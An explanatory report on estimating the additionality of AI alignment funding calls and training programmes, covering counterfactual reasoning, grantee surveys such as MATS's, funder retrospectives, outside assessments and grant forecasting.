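# Measuring whether alignment funding calls created new research or redirected existing work

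## Alignment funding calls and what would count as new research

Alignment research is research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. It includes methods for training models on human feedback, working out what happens inside neural networks, and catching models that behave well only while being tested. Universities, non-profits and AI companies all do it. Since 2015, funders have paid for some of it through targeted calls, which are funding competitions on topics the funder chooses. These are also known as requests for proposals or requests for applications. The funder publishes a description of the research it wants, researchers send in proposals, and reviewers pick some of them.

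A funder can easily count the projects it paid for, but determining how many are new research is much harder. The count includes some work that researchers would have done with other money or were already doing under a different name.

### The main calls

Most of the figures below come from the funders' own announcements.

- 2015: the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit, with money from Elon Musk. Its *AI grant results* (2015) counted about 300 applications asking for some $100m in total. The institute then chose 37 teams to share about $7m, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*.
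- 2021: Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Open Philanthropy offered up to $1m over two years for alignment projects on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models. The call led to $16.6m of funding, by the tally in Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*.
- 2023: OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, with $10m of Superalignment grants for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people.
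- 2025: Open Philanthropy again, with 21 research areas, grants of $50,000 to $5m and a plan to spend about $40m in five months. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* describes the call as partly an experiment to find out how much demand for such money there was.
- 2025: Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, with about $10m in 27 grants for AI safety research.
- 2025: the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body inside the British government, with the Alignment Project.

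The Alignment Project opened on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15m and gave applicants six weeks to apply. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applications, helped those applicants develop full proposals, and announced 60 grants in February 2026. About one in thirteen of all applicants won a grant, and about three in five of those shortlisted. By then, OpenAI, Microsoft and other late joiners had brought the fund to £27m, an average of £450,000 per project if the 60 projects receive all of it. The winners work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

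Both announcements promised a second round in the summer of 2026. By August a notice on the programme's home page, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, said that applications were closed and that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", though it expected to run other academic grants. The notice gives no reason, and the second round had produced no awards. Several members of the team that ran the first round, including the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had left to found a non-profit called Resolution. The timing suggests a connection but does not show that their departure ended the programme.

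Resolution's grant also gives an idea of the scale of funding in 2026. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its grants for technical AI safety at $46m in 2024 and $157m in 2025, and the 2025 figure includes grants outside that year's call. In July 2026 Coefficient committed $160m to Resolution alone. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108m and a further $52m that depends on hiring and on the need for computing power. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes Coefficient's chief executive calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet". The grant is more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. It did not come from an open call, and Resolution and Coefficient went from first conversation to confirmed grant in six weeks. The main funders' expected giving across AI safety in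 2026, including policy work, adds up to well over $1bn, though much of that total is guesswork and some of the money is counted twice.

Because of this growth, a researcher rejected by one fund in 2026 had more places to apply than an applicant had in 2015. A project that won a grant in 2026 would therefore more likely have found money elsewhere without the call.

### What would have happened anyway

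Take some measure of alignment research, such as the number of finished projects or the years that researchers spend on them. Write Y1 for its amount in the world where the grant exists, and Y0 for its amount in the world where it does not. The world without the grant is the counterfactual. Additionality is the difference:

Additionality = Y1 − Y0

Suppose a grantee finishes four alignment papers during her grant, so that Y1 is 4. Additionality is 1 if she would have written three of them anyway and 4 if she would have spent those years on something else entirely, but the four papers look the same in either case.

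Nobody can observe Y0 for a funded researcher, which is what she would have done over the same period without the grant. For a rejected applicant, who is observed only without funding, the missing outcome is what she would have done with a grant. An evaluator therefore has to estimate the missing outcome from other people's results, and the estimate's accuracy depends on how comparable those people are. Rejected applicants, taken as a group, are a poor comparison for funded ones. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* lists expertise and track record among the things reviewers looked for, so the funded applicants would probably have published more than the rejected ones even without the grants.

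Y0 also depends on whether the counterfactual removes one grant or the whole call. Without one particular grant, the Alignment Project could have funded another of the 101 shortlisted proposals, and the field would then have lost only the difference between the two projects. Without the call, the field would have lost all 60 grants and any influence that writing a proposal had on the 740 or so applicants who won nothing (the application effect, as opposed to the award effect of winning).

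When OpenAI joined, it considered a third counterfactual, the same call without its £5.6m. OpenAI wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its contribution "increases the number of already-vetted, high-quality projects" the round could fund. At £450,000 each, that would be about twelve projects. The claim is plausible, given that reviewers had more proposals than money, but it concerns only whether this fund would have paid for the projects. Some of the twelve teams might have found the money elsewhere.

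### New, early, renamed or paid for twice

The clearest success for a funder is a new project, meaning one that nobody would have carried out without the grant. Such a project counts in full towards additionality, whatever its quality. When Open Philanthropy added money to the 2015 call, it said the greatest risk was that the research might not contribute usefully to the field.

Accelerated work is research that would have been done anyway but was done sooner because of the grant. Some funders openly pay for it. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines, offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service to people with a safety project that the credits "could" speed up. The value of finishing a year early depends on the deadline. In most sciences, the benefit is an extra year of use. The founders of Resolution think that AI far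 beyond human ability may arrive within a few years. If they are right, a safety method that comes a year too late is worth very little, and a grant that gets the method finished in time does nearly as much good as one that funds a method nobody would otherwise have developed.

Relabelled work is research whose description changes to suit a funder while its content stays the same. Researchers can relabel their work because calls often cover topics that already have a literature. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network, was a subject in machine learning before Open Philanthropy included it in its 2021 call, so a researcher could fit an existing project to the call by rewriting the introduction.

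A plan that predates a funding call does not prove relabelling, however. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* includes a question about whether applicants rejected by the institute's other schemes could reuse their applications for the Alignment Project. Such a proposal existed before the call, but the research might never have happened without the call, because an earlier scheme had rejected it.

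Funder substitution is one funder's money replacing another's, so that the grant changes who pays for the work but not what work is done. The 2015 call provides a documented case. Musk had capped his contribution at $6m. Open Philanthropy, whose staff and adviser had reviewed the proposals, added $1,186,000 so that the panel could fund all of those it rated strongest. Open Philanthropy then published its view that the call would have been "very unlikely" to fund the extra projects without its grant, since Musk's donation was the only other source. It also thought it fairly likely that some of the projects in the call would have found a funder outside the call, though it doubted that most would have. Both judgements are a funder's forecasts about its own grant and should be treated with caution, but the second is easier to believe because it counts against the grant.

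Displaced work is research on other topics that people gave up to move to the funded one. A fund that tracks only alignment does not record this loss.

Displacement and relabelling are easy to confuse because people call both "redirected" research. If an economist drops a study of auctions to spend two years on alignment, that is displacement, because alignment gains a project and economics loses one. If a computer scientist carries on with her planned study of image classifiers and puts "alignment" in the title, that is relabelling, and no subject gains or loses any research. These funders would see the relabelled study as a waste of money. They would count the economist's move as a success, despite the loss to economics, because bringing in researchers from other fields is much of what they are trying to do. Open Philanthropy encouraged applications in 2025 from people who had "barely thought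 about" its topics, and UK AISI wanted experts from fields that "may have never considered this topic before".

### An invented example with 60 grants

The count of 60 grants and the average cost in this example come from the Alignment Project. The other numbers, including the split between categories, are made up and not based on data about the real grantees.

Suppose all 60 projects start on the same day and take a year. Fifteen are new. Twelve would otherwise have started a year later, and the grant only led those teams to swap the order of two pieces of work. Eighteen are renamed projects that the researchers' own departments would have funded unchanged, and those departments now keep the money. Another funder would have paid for the last 15.

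After one year the funder counts 60 finished alignment projects. Without the call, the 18 renamed projects and the 15 with another possible funder would still have finished, so Y0 is 33 and additionality is 27. After two years the 12 postponed projects would also have finished without the call, so Y0 rises to 45 and additionality falls to 15. An evaluator who goes by titles and abstracts would leave the 18 renamed projects out of Y0, because without the call nobody would have described them as alignment. The apparent additionality would then be 45 after one year and 33 after two.

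The answer also depends on the level at which one counts. Suppose 10 of the 15 new projects took researchers away from other subjects, and the other five employed people who would otherwise have left research. Every row of the table except the first shows the situation after two years.

| Level | What the evaluator counts | Additional |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Grantees whose research in the first year differed from what it would have been | 27 |
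| Project | Funded projects that would never have happened | 15 |
| Field | Alignment projects, if the other funder keeps the money it saves | 15 |
| Field | Alignment projects, if the other funder pays for 15 more of them | 30 |
| All of science | Projects on any subject, if the other funder keeps the money | 5 |
| All of science | Projects on any subject, if the other funder pays for 15 more | 20 |

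How the other funder uses its savings can therefore double the call's effect on the field, and the grantees may not know what it does with them. At £450,000 a grant, the call costs £27m, which is £1.8m for each additional alignment project if the other funder keeps its savings and £900,000 if it spends them on alignment.

The higher figures hold only if people are available to run the extra 15 projects, and experienced alignment researchers are scarce. Resolution calls this shortage a bottleneck to spending the available money and concedes that it may worsen the shortage by trying to recruit the same people as everyone else. If the other funder's 15 new projects only drew staff away from 15 existing alignment projects, the field's gain would drop from 30 back to 15, even though every organisation involved would have started a project.

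Which row matters depends on who is asking. A philanthropist who believes that alignment is far more urgent than auction theory can reasonably count only the research added to the alignment field, while a government that funds both has reason to count the research added across all of science.

### Asking applicants in advance

Before awarding a grant, a funder can at least ask whether the research would happen without it. The UK institute does this in a separate and smaller scheme, the Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025 with grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI safety and security. Under the rules in UK AISI's *Grants*, proposals should "offer research that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project had no such condition among its first-stage criteria, which were relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability to deliver.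 Innovation comes closest, but it compares a proposal with existing research, and a highly original project might have gone ahead without the grant.

The Challenge Fund sets the right condition, but an applicant's assurance cannot show that a project meets it, because applicants have an incentive to give that assurance whether or not it is true. UK AISI's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund* reports more than a hundred applications in the first three months. Suppose exactly a hundred came in, and half of those projects would have gone ahead without the funding. Anyone who has read the rules will give the assurance, so the institute would receive a hundred assurances, 50 of them false, and would be no better able to tell which projects needed the funding than before it asked.

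Even an honest applicant can be wrong about whether her project depends on the grant. She knows her own plans, but not whether another funder would say yes in six months, or whether her department would find the money if she were turned down. She knows even less about what another funder would do with the money it saved by not funding her project.

Supervision after the award doesn't help much either. Both schemes pay monthly in arrears against milestone reports, and UK AISI requires Alignment Project grantees to submit a final report on findings and deliverables. These reports can show in some detail what a team did with the money (Y1), but not what it would have done without it (Y0).

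The institute has one way to test the assurances, which is to check how many of the applicants it rejected for the Challenge Fund did the research anyway. If many did, the assurances were unreliable. If hardly any did, the assurances were roughly true for the rejected applicants, but the winners, whom the reviewers thought stronger, may have been more likely to find money elsewhere.

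## What grantees say they would have done without the money

The simplest way to estimate what researchers would have done without a grant is to ask them. Months or years after the award, the funder surveys its grantees with a question such as "Would this project have happened without us?" and publishes the share who say no.

In AI safety, the best-documented cases are training programmes, which give people a mentor, a research project and often a stipend for a few weeks or months. Like research calls, these programmes choose from many applicants and support alignment work. But fellows are mostly at the start of their careers and get teaching and colleagues as well as money, while the winner of a research grant is often an established scientist with a department and other funders to turn to. A result from a training programme may therefore not hold for a call.

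### Turning answers into a percentage

Many people answer "probably", "partly" or "don't know", and the evaluator needs a rule for scoring those answers. Evaluators of energy-saving subsidies have long used such rules to estimate what share of buyers would have bought, say, an efficient boiler without the subsidy. Froio, Kumar and Felder (2020) reviewed 120 evaluations of energy programmes and found that most estimates of this share came from surveys.

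One set of rules comes from Energy Trust, an American organisation that pays households and firms to save energy. As Degens, Castor and Kociolek (2013), in *Energy Trust Free Ridership Methodology*, explain, the organisation phones people about a month after they receive their cheque, while they still remember the decision. It asks what they would have done without the programme and how much the programme influenced them, and it gives the two answers equal weight:

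Chance of acting anyway = 0.5 × plan score + 0.5 × influence score

The plan score is 1 for people who would have done exactly the same, 0.5 for those who would have kept some of the energy savings, and 0 for those who would have kept none. The influence score runs from 0 ("extremely influential") to 1 ("not at all influential") in steps of 0.25. Suppose a grantee scored this way says she would have done the same project anyway, but rates the grant's influence at four out of five, which gives an influence score of 0.25. Her overall score is the average of the two, 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625, and the funder would count the remaining 37.5% of her project as additional. If she answers "don't know" to one question, the evaluator uses the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores she could have had.

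The equal weights are a convention that Energy Trust uses because it has no grounds for trusting one answer over the other. Someone whose two answers completely contradict each other therefore scores 0.5. Different weights would give a different percentage from the same interviews.

### What the training programmes publish

In September 2026 an evaluation specialist from outside the field audited what 17 AI safety talent programmes had made public. The programmes included the research fellowship MATS, the course provider BlueDot Impact and Anthropic's fellowship.

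| What the programme had done | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Published a comparison group or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Fixed its outcome measures before a cohort started | 0 |
| Published the full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Published the response rate of its survey | 2 |
| Published caveats next to its main figure | 2 |

Every programme that mentioned a counterfactual estimated it by asking its own participants. BlueDot reported that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but did not define such roles or say how many graduates the figure was based on.

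Some programmes may have evidence they have not published. MATS says that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail without releasing the results. The audit prompted ML4Good, a training programme outside the 17, to publish an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. That assessment gives a response rate and costs but has no comparison group. ML4Good says it will try to add one for its next cohort.

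### The MATS survey

In 2024, MATS surveyed the alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. The *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that 46% replied, and that 78% of respondents said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. When asked whether the programme had sped up the publication, 10% said it had by more than six months and 14% by one to six months.

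There were 72 respondents, which implies about 157 alumni. The report gives the 78% as a share of "respondents", but that would be 56 people, more than the 49 or so (68%) who had published any alignment research. The 78% therefore almost certainly refers to those 49. That is about 38 people, a quarter of all alumni. On the same basis, the figures for speed come to about five and seven people. The most common type of publication was a post on LessWrong, an online forum, and for this question a forum post counts as much as a conference paper.

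Non-response matters more than the choice of denominator. This calculation assumes that alumni with publications replied at the same 46% rate as everyone else. If all the non-respondents would have said their publication would have happened anyway, the share of all publishing alumni who agree with the 78% is 0.46 × 0.78, or about 36%. If all of them would have agreed with the 78%, the share is 36% plus the missing 54%, or about 90%. The gap between these bounds always equals the non-response rate, so more favourable answers would have raised both bounds without narrowing the gap.

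The true share is unlikely to be at either extreme, since all the alumni who did not respond would have to give the same answer. If they were half as likely as the respondents to credit MATS, the overall share would be 57%. There is some reason to think the respondents' share is too high. MATS surveyed alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies, and it described that sample as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful alumni and as evidence about the upper bound of its impact.

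The 78% also combines two different answers, that the paper "possibly" would not have happened and that it "probably" would not have. Someone who answers "possibly" may still think the paper probably would have happened. MATS does not publish the split, so suppose that 24 of the 38 said "possibly" and 14 said "probably". Counting only the "probably" answers would lower the figure to 29%. Counting each "possibly" as a 25% chance and each "probably" as a 75% chance would give 34%.

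The survey also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, which was $4,800 a month in summer 2023. The audit describes this as perhaps the most significant finding in the report, because people willing to work unpaid are the most likely to have reached alignment research by another route. That is a fair worry, but the answer is mainly evidence about the stipend. Those alumni still wanted the rest of the programme, and 72% of alumni rated the mentoring as the most valuable part or a significant part of it. The same answer from someone who won a research grant would be much worse news for the funder, because money is most of what a research grant provides.

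### Speed and new organisations

MATS replied to the audit that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, and that it doesn't aim for every hire to be one that wouldn't have happened without it. It deliberately picks the strongest applicants, and it argued that the best of them would presumably have gone elsewhere if they'd had a better option. That would make MATS their best option, but their second-best may still have been alignment research, perhaps in a doctoral programme or with a grant of their own.

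Accelerating work is still a legitimate aim. The 2024 survey is weak evidence that MATS achieves it, since only about 12 of the 49 published alumni reported a gain of a month or more. But the question was about publications, while MATS's aim is to help people's careers. The time from application to first job would be a better measure, and MATS could collect it for rejected applicants too.

MATS also points to the organisations its alumni have founded. One alumnus wrote that "Apollo Research would counterfactually not exist without MATS"; Apollo tests AI models for deception. The founder of Cadenza Labs thought it would probably not have existed in any form without MATS. The answer about Timaeus, which studies how neural networks develop during training, was that something like its research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but that MATS probably brought it forward by more than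 a year.

A few cases like these could matter more than all the publications in the survey, but they rest on founders' own judgements, and MATS chose which ones to print. The founder of PRISM Eval, another alignment organisation, ticked both "sped up" by more than six months and "possibly no version of this would have happened otherwise". A founder who is unsure can reasonably tick both, but an evaluator who adds up the ticks will count the organisation twice, once as accelerated and once as new.

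### How accurate the answers are

No published study has checked alignment researchers' answers against an experiment. Economists have done so for other programmes, mostly with discouraging results.

Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2021), in *Are Participants Good Evaluators?*, used three American experiments on employment programmes. Each experiment assigned places at random, so the economists could estimate how much the programme had helped different kinds of people. They then checked whether people with larger estimated gains also gave the programme more credit. In two of the experiments they found essentially no relationship. In the third they found a modest one, which they suspect was due to a differently worded question.

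The participants seem to have judged the programme by what they could see. In data from one of the job-training experiments, Smith and colleagues found that participants rated the programme higher if they had received more services or were doing better than before they joined. Similarly, a young researcher who had no papers before a fellowship and two after it will probably credit the fellowship, although researchers at that stage tend to publish more each year with or without one.

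A business competition in Nigeria is a closer parallel to a funding call. The organisers drew 729 of the winners at random from 1,841 semi-finalists, according to the World Bank's blog Development Impact, and the awards averaged $50,000. McKenzie (2016), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, asked winners how their businesses would be doing if they had lost, and losers how theirs would be doing if they had won. The lottery made the two groups comparable, so he could check each group's guesses against the other group's results. Winners overestimated how much the award had helped them, both in running a business at all and in making it grow. Losers were about right on whether they would be running a business, but they greatly overestimated how much it would have grown. The answers also couldn't be used to identify which groups had gained most, which a funder would need to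 know to choose better grantees.

Jakiela and co-authors found a counter-example in a randomised trial of training and cash grants in Kenya, where participants held "remarkably accurate beliefs" about how the help had affected what work they did. People may find it easier to judge a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether they would be self-employed, than an amount. If so, alignment grantees' answers about whether they would have stayed in the field deserve more trust than their answers about how many papers the grant added, although McKenzie's winners misjudged even a yes-or-no outcome.

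Alignment researchers also have reasons to give the funding too much credit. They may be grateful, hope for a renewal from the same funder, or need a reference from a mentor they met on the programme. In MATS's 2025 survey, 21 respondents named such a reference as one of the ways the programme had helped them. Hindsight can instead lead grantees to give the funding too little credit. EPATEE's *Evaluating net energy savings* warns that people whose project has gone well tend to believe they would have done it anyway.

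Prior commitment to the field can also make answers unreliable, even honest ones. Holton and Yagudin, whom AI Safety Camp commissioned to assess its research programme, pointed out that the camp draws people already interested in AI safety. Some who seemed to take a big step into the field after the camp might not have needed it. Such a person may sincerely name the camp as the turning point simply because it was their first opportunity.

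### Asking better questions

A funder could ask about plans before it announces its decisions. Each applicant would state the percentage chance that she will do the project within two years if this application fails, and list her other applications and any money her department has offered. A percentage is clearer than "possibly", and the funder can check the list later. Someone other than the reviewers would have to collect the answers and keep them sealed until the awards were final, so that applicants would have no incentive to sound needy.

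The funder could then check these forecasts against what the rejected applicants did. Suppose they had put the chance of going ahead at 20% on average, and 35% of them did go ahead. The funder would have learned that applicants underestimate their alternatives, and should raise the winners' forecasts by at least as much. (The audit's author proposes going further, with a formal comparison of applicants on either side of the cutoff.)

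Rejected applicants have less reason to answer a survey, but a funder could pay them to respond. It can also often find out from public profiles and conference papers whether they now work on alignment. Many rejected applicants also reapply. For its summer 2026 programme, MATS (2026) counted about 2,200 applicants, made about 120 offers and put about 63 people on a waiting list. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the applicants said they had applied before. MATS could add a question to its application form asking returning applicants what they have done since they last applied.

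### Whether someone else would have filled the post

When an alumnus of a programme gets a job in alignment, the field gains a researcher only if the alumnus would not otherwise have entered the field and the employer would not otherwise have hired someone as good. A funder needs to know both, but even accurate answers from participants would cover only the first.

Suppose 40 of 100 such hires would never have entered alignment without the programme. If the employers had equally good candidates for 30 of those 40 posts, the programme added ten researchers. A survey of alumni can at best measure the 40. The true gain could be somewhat above ten, because a runner-up who loses one post may fill another alignment post that would have stayed empty.

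Which of the two conditions is harder to meet depends on seniority. Weronika Żurek's review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* finds strong pipelines of young technical researchers but a shortage of senior people who could mentor them. If one person had not taken a junior post, someone comparable therefore probably would have. Some of what MATS alumni value also seems to help them compete for posts. In the 2025 survey, 30 respondents named a stronger CV, which helps its owner get a job but improves the field's research only if it helps an employer choose well. Another 32 named better research or technical skills, which could improve the research regardless of who else had applied.

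Research calls face the same test, with the next proposal on the shortlist in place of the employer's other candidate.

Only employers, or the funder's own reviewers, can say who the alternative was. An employer could say at the time of hiring, while the other finalists are still fresh in mind, who else reached the last round and what it would have done if this person had not applied. The audit found no programme that had published such answers. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, came closest. It reported 15 hires of people whom the hiring organisation had not otherwise been considering, though this does not show whether the organisation had an equally good candidate. MATS has interviewed organisations about the kinds of people they need, but it calls the result a synthesis of impressions, "not a quantitative study".

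## Funders' retrospectives and outside reviews of past grants

A funder can look at what grantees did with the money instead of asking what they would have done without it. A retrospective is a review, usually written a year or more after the award, that compares a grant's results with what the funder expected. The funder's staff or an outsider may write it. If a grantee promised a method for catching deceptive models and other researchers now use it, the reviewer will call the grant a success.

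A grant can fund successful research that would have been done anyway, and it can also add new research that fails. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

| | Would have happened anyway | Would not have happened without the grant |
|---|---|---|
| **Met expectations** | An established group publishes the interpretability paper it had planned, which its department would have funded | A number theorist leaves her subject for a year and proves a useful result about how models learn |
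| **Fell short** | The group does the planned work, but the method fails | The number theorist spends her year on alignment and proves nothing |

A retrospective can show whether a grant succeeded, but not its additionality, meaning whether the research would have happened without the grant. Knowing how many grants succeeded and how many were additional is still not enough to work out how much successful research the fund added. Suppose 11 of 23 grants succeeded, and 12 of the 23 paid for research that would not otherwise have happened. If the 11 successes were the 11 projects that would have gone ahead anyway, the fund added no successful research. If they were all among the other 12, it added 11 successful projects. The reviewer therefore has to judge success and additionality together for each grant.

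### The Long-Term Future Fund

The 11 successes out of 23 come from Nuño Sempere's review, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). The fund made small grants to people working to reduce catastrophic risks, many of them in AI safety. Sempere looked at the grant rounds from November 2018 and April 2019, so grantees had at least two years to produce something. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google and two online forums, and contacted few people directly. He left out five grants worth $195,000 because of possible conflicts of interest.

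The other 23 grants came to $803,650. Sempere judged six of them more successful than expected, five as successful as expected, three less successful than hoped and three unsuccessful. He found too little information to judge the remaining six. The success rate is 48% if all six failed and 74% if they all succeeded. Weighted by grant size, the range is wider, from 41% to 76%, because the six averaged $48,000 each and the others $30,000. Counting all six as failures would be too harsh, since Sempere followed up on some of the grants he could find little about and learned of work that was unpublished or hard to find.

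Sempere did not ask whether the projects would have gone ahead without the grants, though both examples he published touch on it. One was a $50,000 grant to a community centre in Moscow. Its organiser told him that the money had kept the centre open until 2020, after which it supported itself. The organiser was claiming additionality, but the rating ("as successful as expected") measured how well the centre had done.

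The other example was $39,000 for Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment. Sempere noted that Miles also received about $12,000 a year from his audience, which lowered the fund's "Shapley value". This game-theory rule divides credit by averaging what each funder adds on joining, over every order in which the funders could have joined. Suppose a series of videos has two funders. If it needs both grants, removing either one ends the series, so each grant's additionality is the whole series. If either grant would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so each grant's additionality is zero. The Shapley value gives each funder half the credit in both cases, so it cannot replace an estimate of the counterfactual.

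Sempere also found that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed had significantly better results. He suggested that people may start work unpaid, show that they can do it and get paid later. A fund that favoured such people would raise its success rate but might lower its additionality, since they might have carried on without pay.

There seems to be no later public review of the fund's results, although the fund grew a great deal. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported 327 grants and $12.16m paid out between January 2022 and April 2023. Fifty-two grantees from that period asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. One of the fund's managers wrote in 2024 that it had commissioned some retrospective evaluation but was unhappy with the results.

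Giving What We Can, an outside group, examined how the fund chose its grants. Its report, *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, recommended the fund to donors, citing strong applicants and a good basic selection process. The group spent about ten researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated, including planning and correspondence. Its main criticism was that the fund should keep fuller records of why it made grants. Sempere had also found the reasoning behind some grants opaque. If a funder doesn't write down what it expects from a grant, a reviewer has to guess what would have counted as success.

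In August 2026, the LTFF's managers announced in EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that they were closing the fund. A new Transformative AI Fund with different managers has taken over much of its work. Giving What We Can will probably evaluate the new fund in early 2027, once the fund has made enough grants to review, according to its *Effective Altruism Funds*.

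### Reviews by Manifund and Coefficient Giving

Manifund, an online funding platform, gives experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to award as they choose. Richardson reviewed some of these awards for Manifund in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*, partly to attract donors to its 2025 programme. Richardson had recently joined the organisation and called the review "low-confidence hot takes", but did consider what would have happened without the awards.

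In late 2023 four of the experts gave $143,200 to the team that became Timaeus, which later received $500,000 from another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Richardson thought the team would probably have got the later money anyway, and that Manifund had brought Timaeus into existence several months sooner. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus agreed about the time saved, but was "pretty sure" the early grant had played a significant role in winning the later ones, which would mean it did more than speed things up. MATS also claims to have saved Timaeus a year or more. A reviewer could not simply add Manifund's several months to that figure, because the two periods may overlap.

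The effect of Manifund's funding on a smaller project is unclear. Gavin Leech asked for between $8,000 and $17,000 to update a survey of AI safety research. Two of Manifund's experts quickly gave $9,000, then Open Philanthropy added $5,000 and other donors gave $12,000. The later donations came to $17,000, the most Leech had asked for. If those donors would have given anyway, Manifund's experts only got the survey started sooner. But Richardson credits the programme with making the project visible to other donors, and Open Philanthropy heard of it through a Manifund post. If the first $9,000 attracted the rest, it made the whole survey possible. A funder could find out by asking the later donors whether they would have given without it.

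Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026) reviews a call for organisations that help people into careers with a large social benefit. Most of the named grantees work on subjects such as global health, so the review is not evidence about alignment research. It is unusual in reporting forecasts that staff made beforehand. They gave a 25% chance of receiving more than 40 applications, and 474 arrived. They expected to spend about $5m and awarded $13.1m to 28 organisations.

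Those forecasts were about demand for the money. Coefficient published the retrospective while it was still making the awards, so it had no results to report, only a modelled return of about $5,500 in social benefit for every dollar. Several of the strongest applicants were new to the staff, which suggests that Coefficient would not have funded them without an open call. Other funders might have, however. The grantees include programmes at the World Bank and Johns Hopkins University, which have many other possible sources of funding.

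Coefficient Giving does not appear to have published a retrospective on its $40m call for technical AI safety research in 2025 or on the 2021 call. The 2025 grants are still recent, but most projects from the 2021 call should have finished.

### The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp, a training programme that puts people into small research teams for a few weeks or months, paid the consultancy Arb Research $10,000 for an assessment, in which Arb tried to estimate additionality directly. Holton and Yagudin (2024), in *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, traced the careers of 101 people from three of the camps. Of these, 21 had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and had published something since, not counting the camp project and work that followed from it. Holton and Yagudin then removed people with earlier research experience in AI or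 a related field, because they might have moved into AI safety without the camp. That left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, whom the camp had plausibly turned towards AI safety.

They also surveyed participants from all the camps. Four of the 24 respondents said the camp had been pivotal. That is 17% of respondents, but only 1.6% of all 249 participants if none of the non-respondents would have said the same. Holton and Yagudin preferred the figure from the career histories and estimated that a future camp would turn 5–10% of its participants into new researchers. With about 100 participants a year and a budget of $60,000 to $300,000, each new researcher would cost $6,000 to $60,000.

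The count of eight could be too high, because there was no comparison group. It could also be too low, because it excludes experienced researchers. For a research call, this method would leave out an expert in computer vision who moved into alignment because of a grant. An evaluator would need to look at what such people were working on before and after the grant.

The assessment was not fully independent. Two of Arb's directors had attended the camp, and they and the camp's organisers commented on a draft. The report presents one of the two, Gavin Leech, who also wrote the survey of AI safety research, as a typical researcher whom the camp produced. Holton and Yagudin disclosed these connections. Holton, who carried out the investigation, had expected to find almost nobody whose path the camp had changed, which makes deliberate flattery less likely.

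### Who should evaluate the grants

Ryan Kidd of MATS has argued that a grant-maker's own staff may be better evaluators than independent specialists. He says Coefficient Giving's unpublished investigations of MATS were highly detailed, and he expects it has investigated its other large grantees too. He thinks that judging an AI safety programme takes detailed knowledge of the research and of how AI might develop, and that Coefficient employs most of the people who have it. Researchers disagree even about whether training models on human feedback, one of the field's best-known methods, has made AI safer.

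Kidd's critics replied that almost everyone in other fields prefers independent reviews, because funders benefit when their own grants look good. They added that choosing the best available grant and measuring what a grant changed are different skills. Kidd agreed that a capable independent team would be better, but said people with the right expertise are hard to hire. He also suggested that AI Safety Camp had commissioned its assessment because it was struggling to raise money, and that better-funded programmes had less reason to commission one.

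Kidd's argument is stronger on whether research was valuable than on additionality. An evaluator needs no view about human feedback to check whether a rejected applicant did the project anyway. The evaluator would need expert help to decide whether a project was new or only relabelled, and the funder's help to learn who else had considered paying for it. An independent evaluator with access to the funder's files and a few alignment researchers to consult could therefore assess additionality.

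The funder need not publish everything such an evaluator finds. Sempere kept most of his verdicts on individual grants private, because a bad public review could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and because he might be wrong. He shared those verdicts with some of the fund's managers and published the totals.

### Forecasting what a grant will change

A funder can also ask for a forecast before it decides. FutureSearch, which sells an AI forecasting tool, made such forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals that were up for funding at the end of July 2026. Its *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* reports each proposal's chance of success if a donor gives none, part or all of the amount requested. The 54 forecasts cost $57 in total.

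Success here means that, by the end of 2028, outsiders have made some documented use of the organisation's new work that took significant money or effort. For Transluce, which builds tools for examining AI models, two frontier labs or government institutes would have to report using its tools in official evaluations.

| Proposal | Amount sought | Chance with no donation | Chance with full amount | Difference (points) |
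|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $171,000 | 78% | 81% | 3 |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 49% | 3 |
| Apart Research | $820,000 | 37% | 59% | 22 |
| Understanding Trust | $144,000 | 22% | 33% | 11 |
| Transluce | $1.96m | 21% | 31% | 10 |

The percentages are forecasts of success, and the difference between them is a forecast of additionality. Tarbell's proposal is the most likely of the 18 to succeed without the donation, but the full amount would add only three percentage points to its chance of success. FutureSearch explains that a donor who looked only at how often funded projects succeed would be misled, because donors choose projects they expect to succeed.

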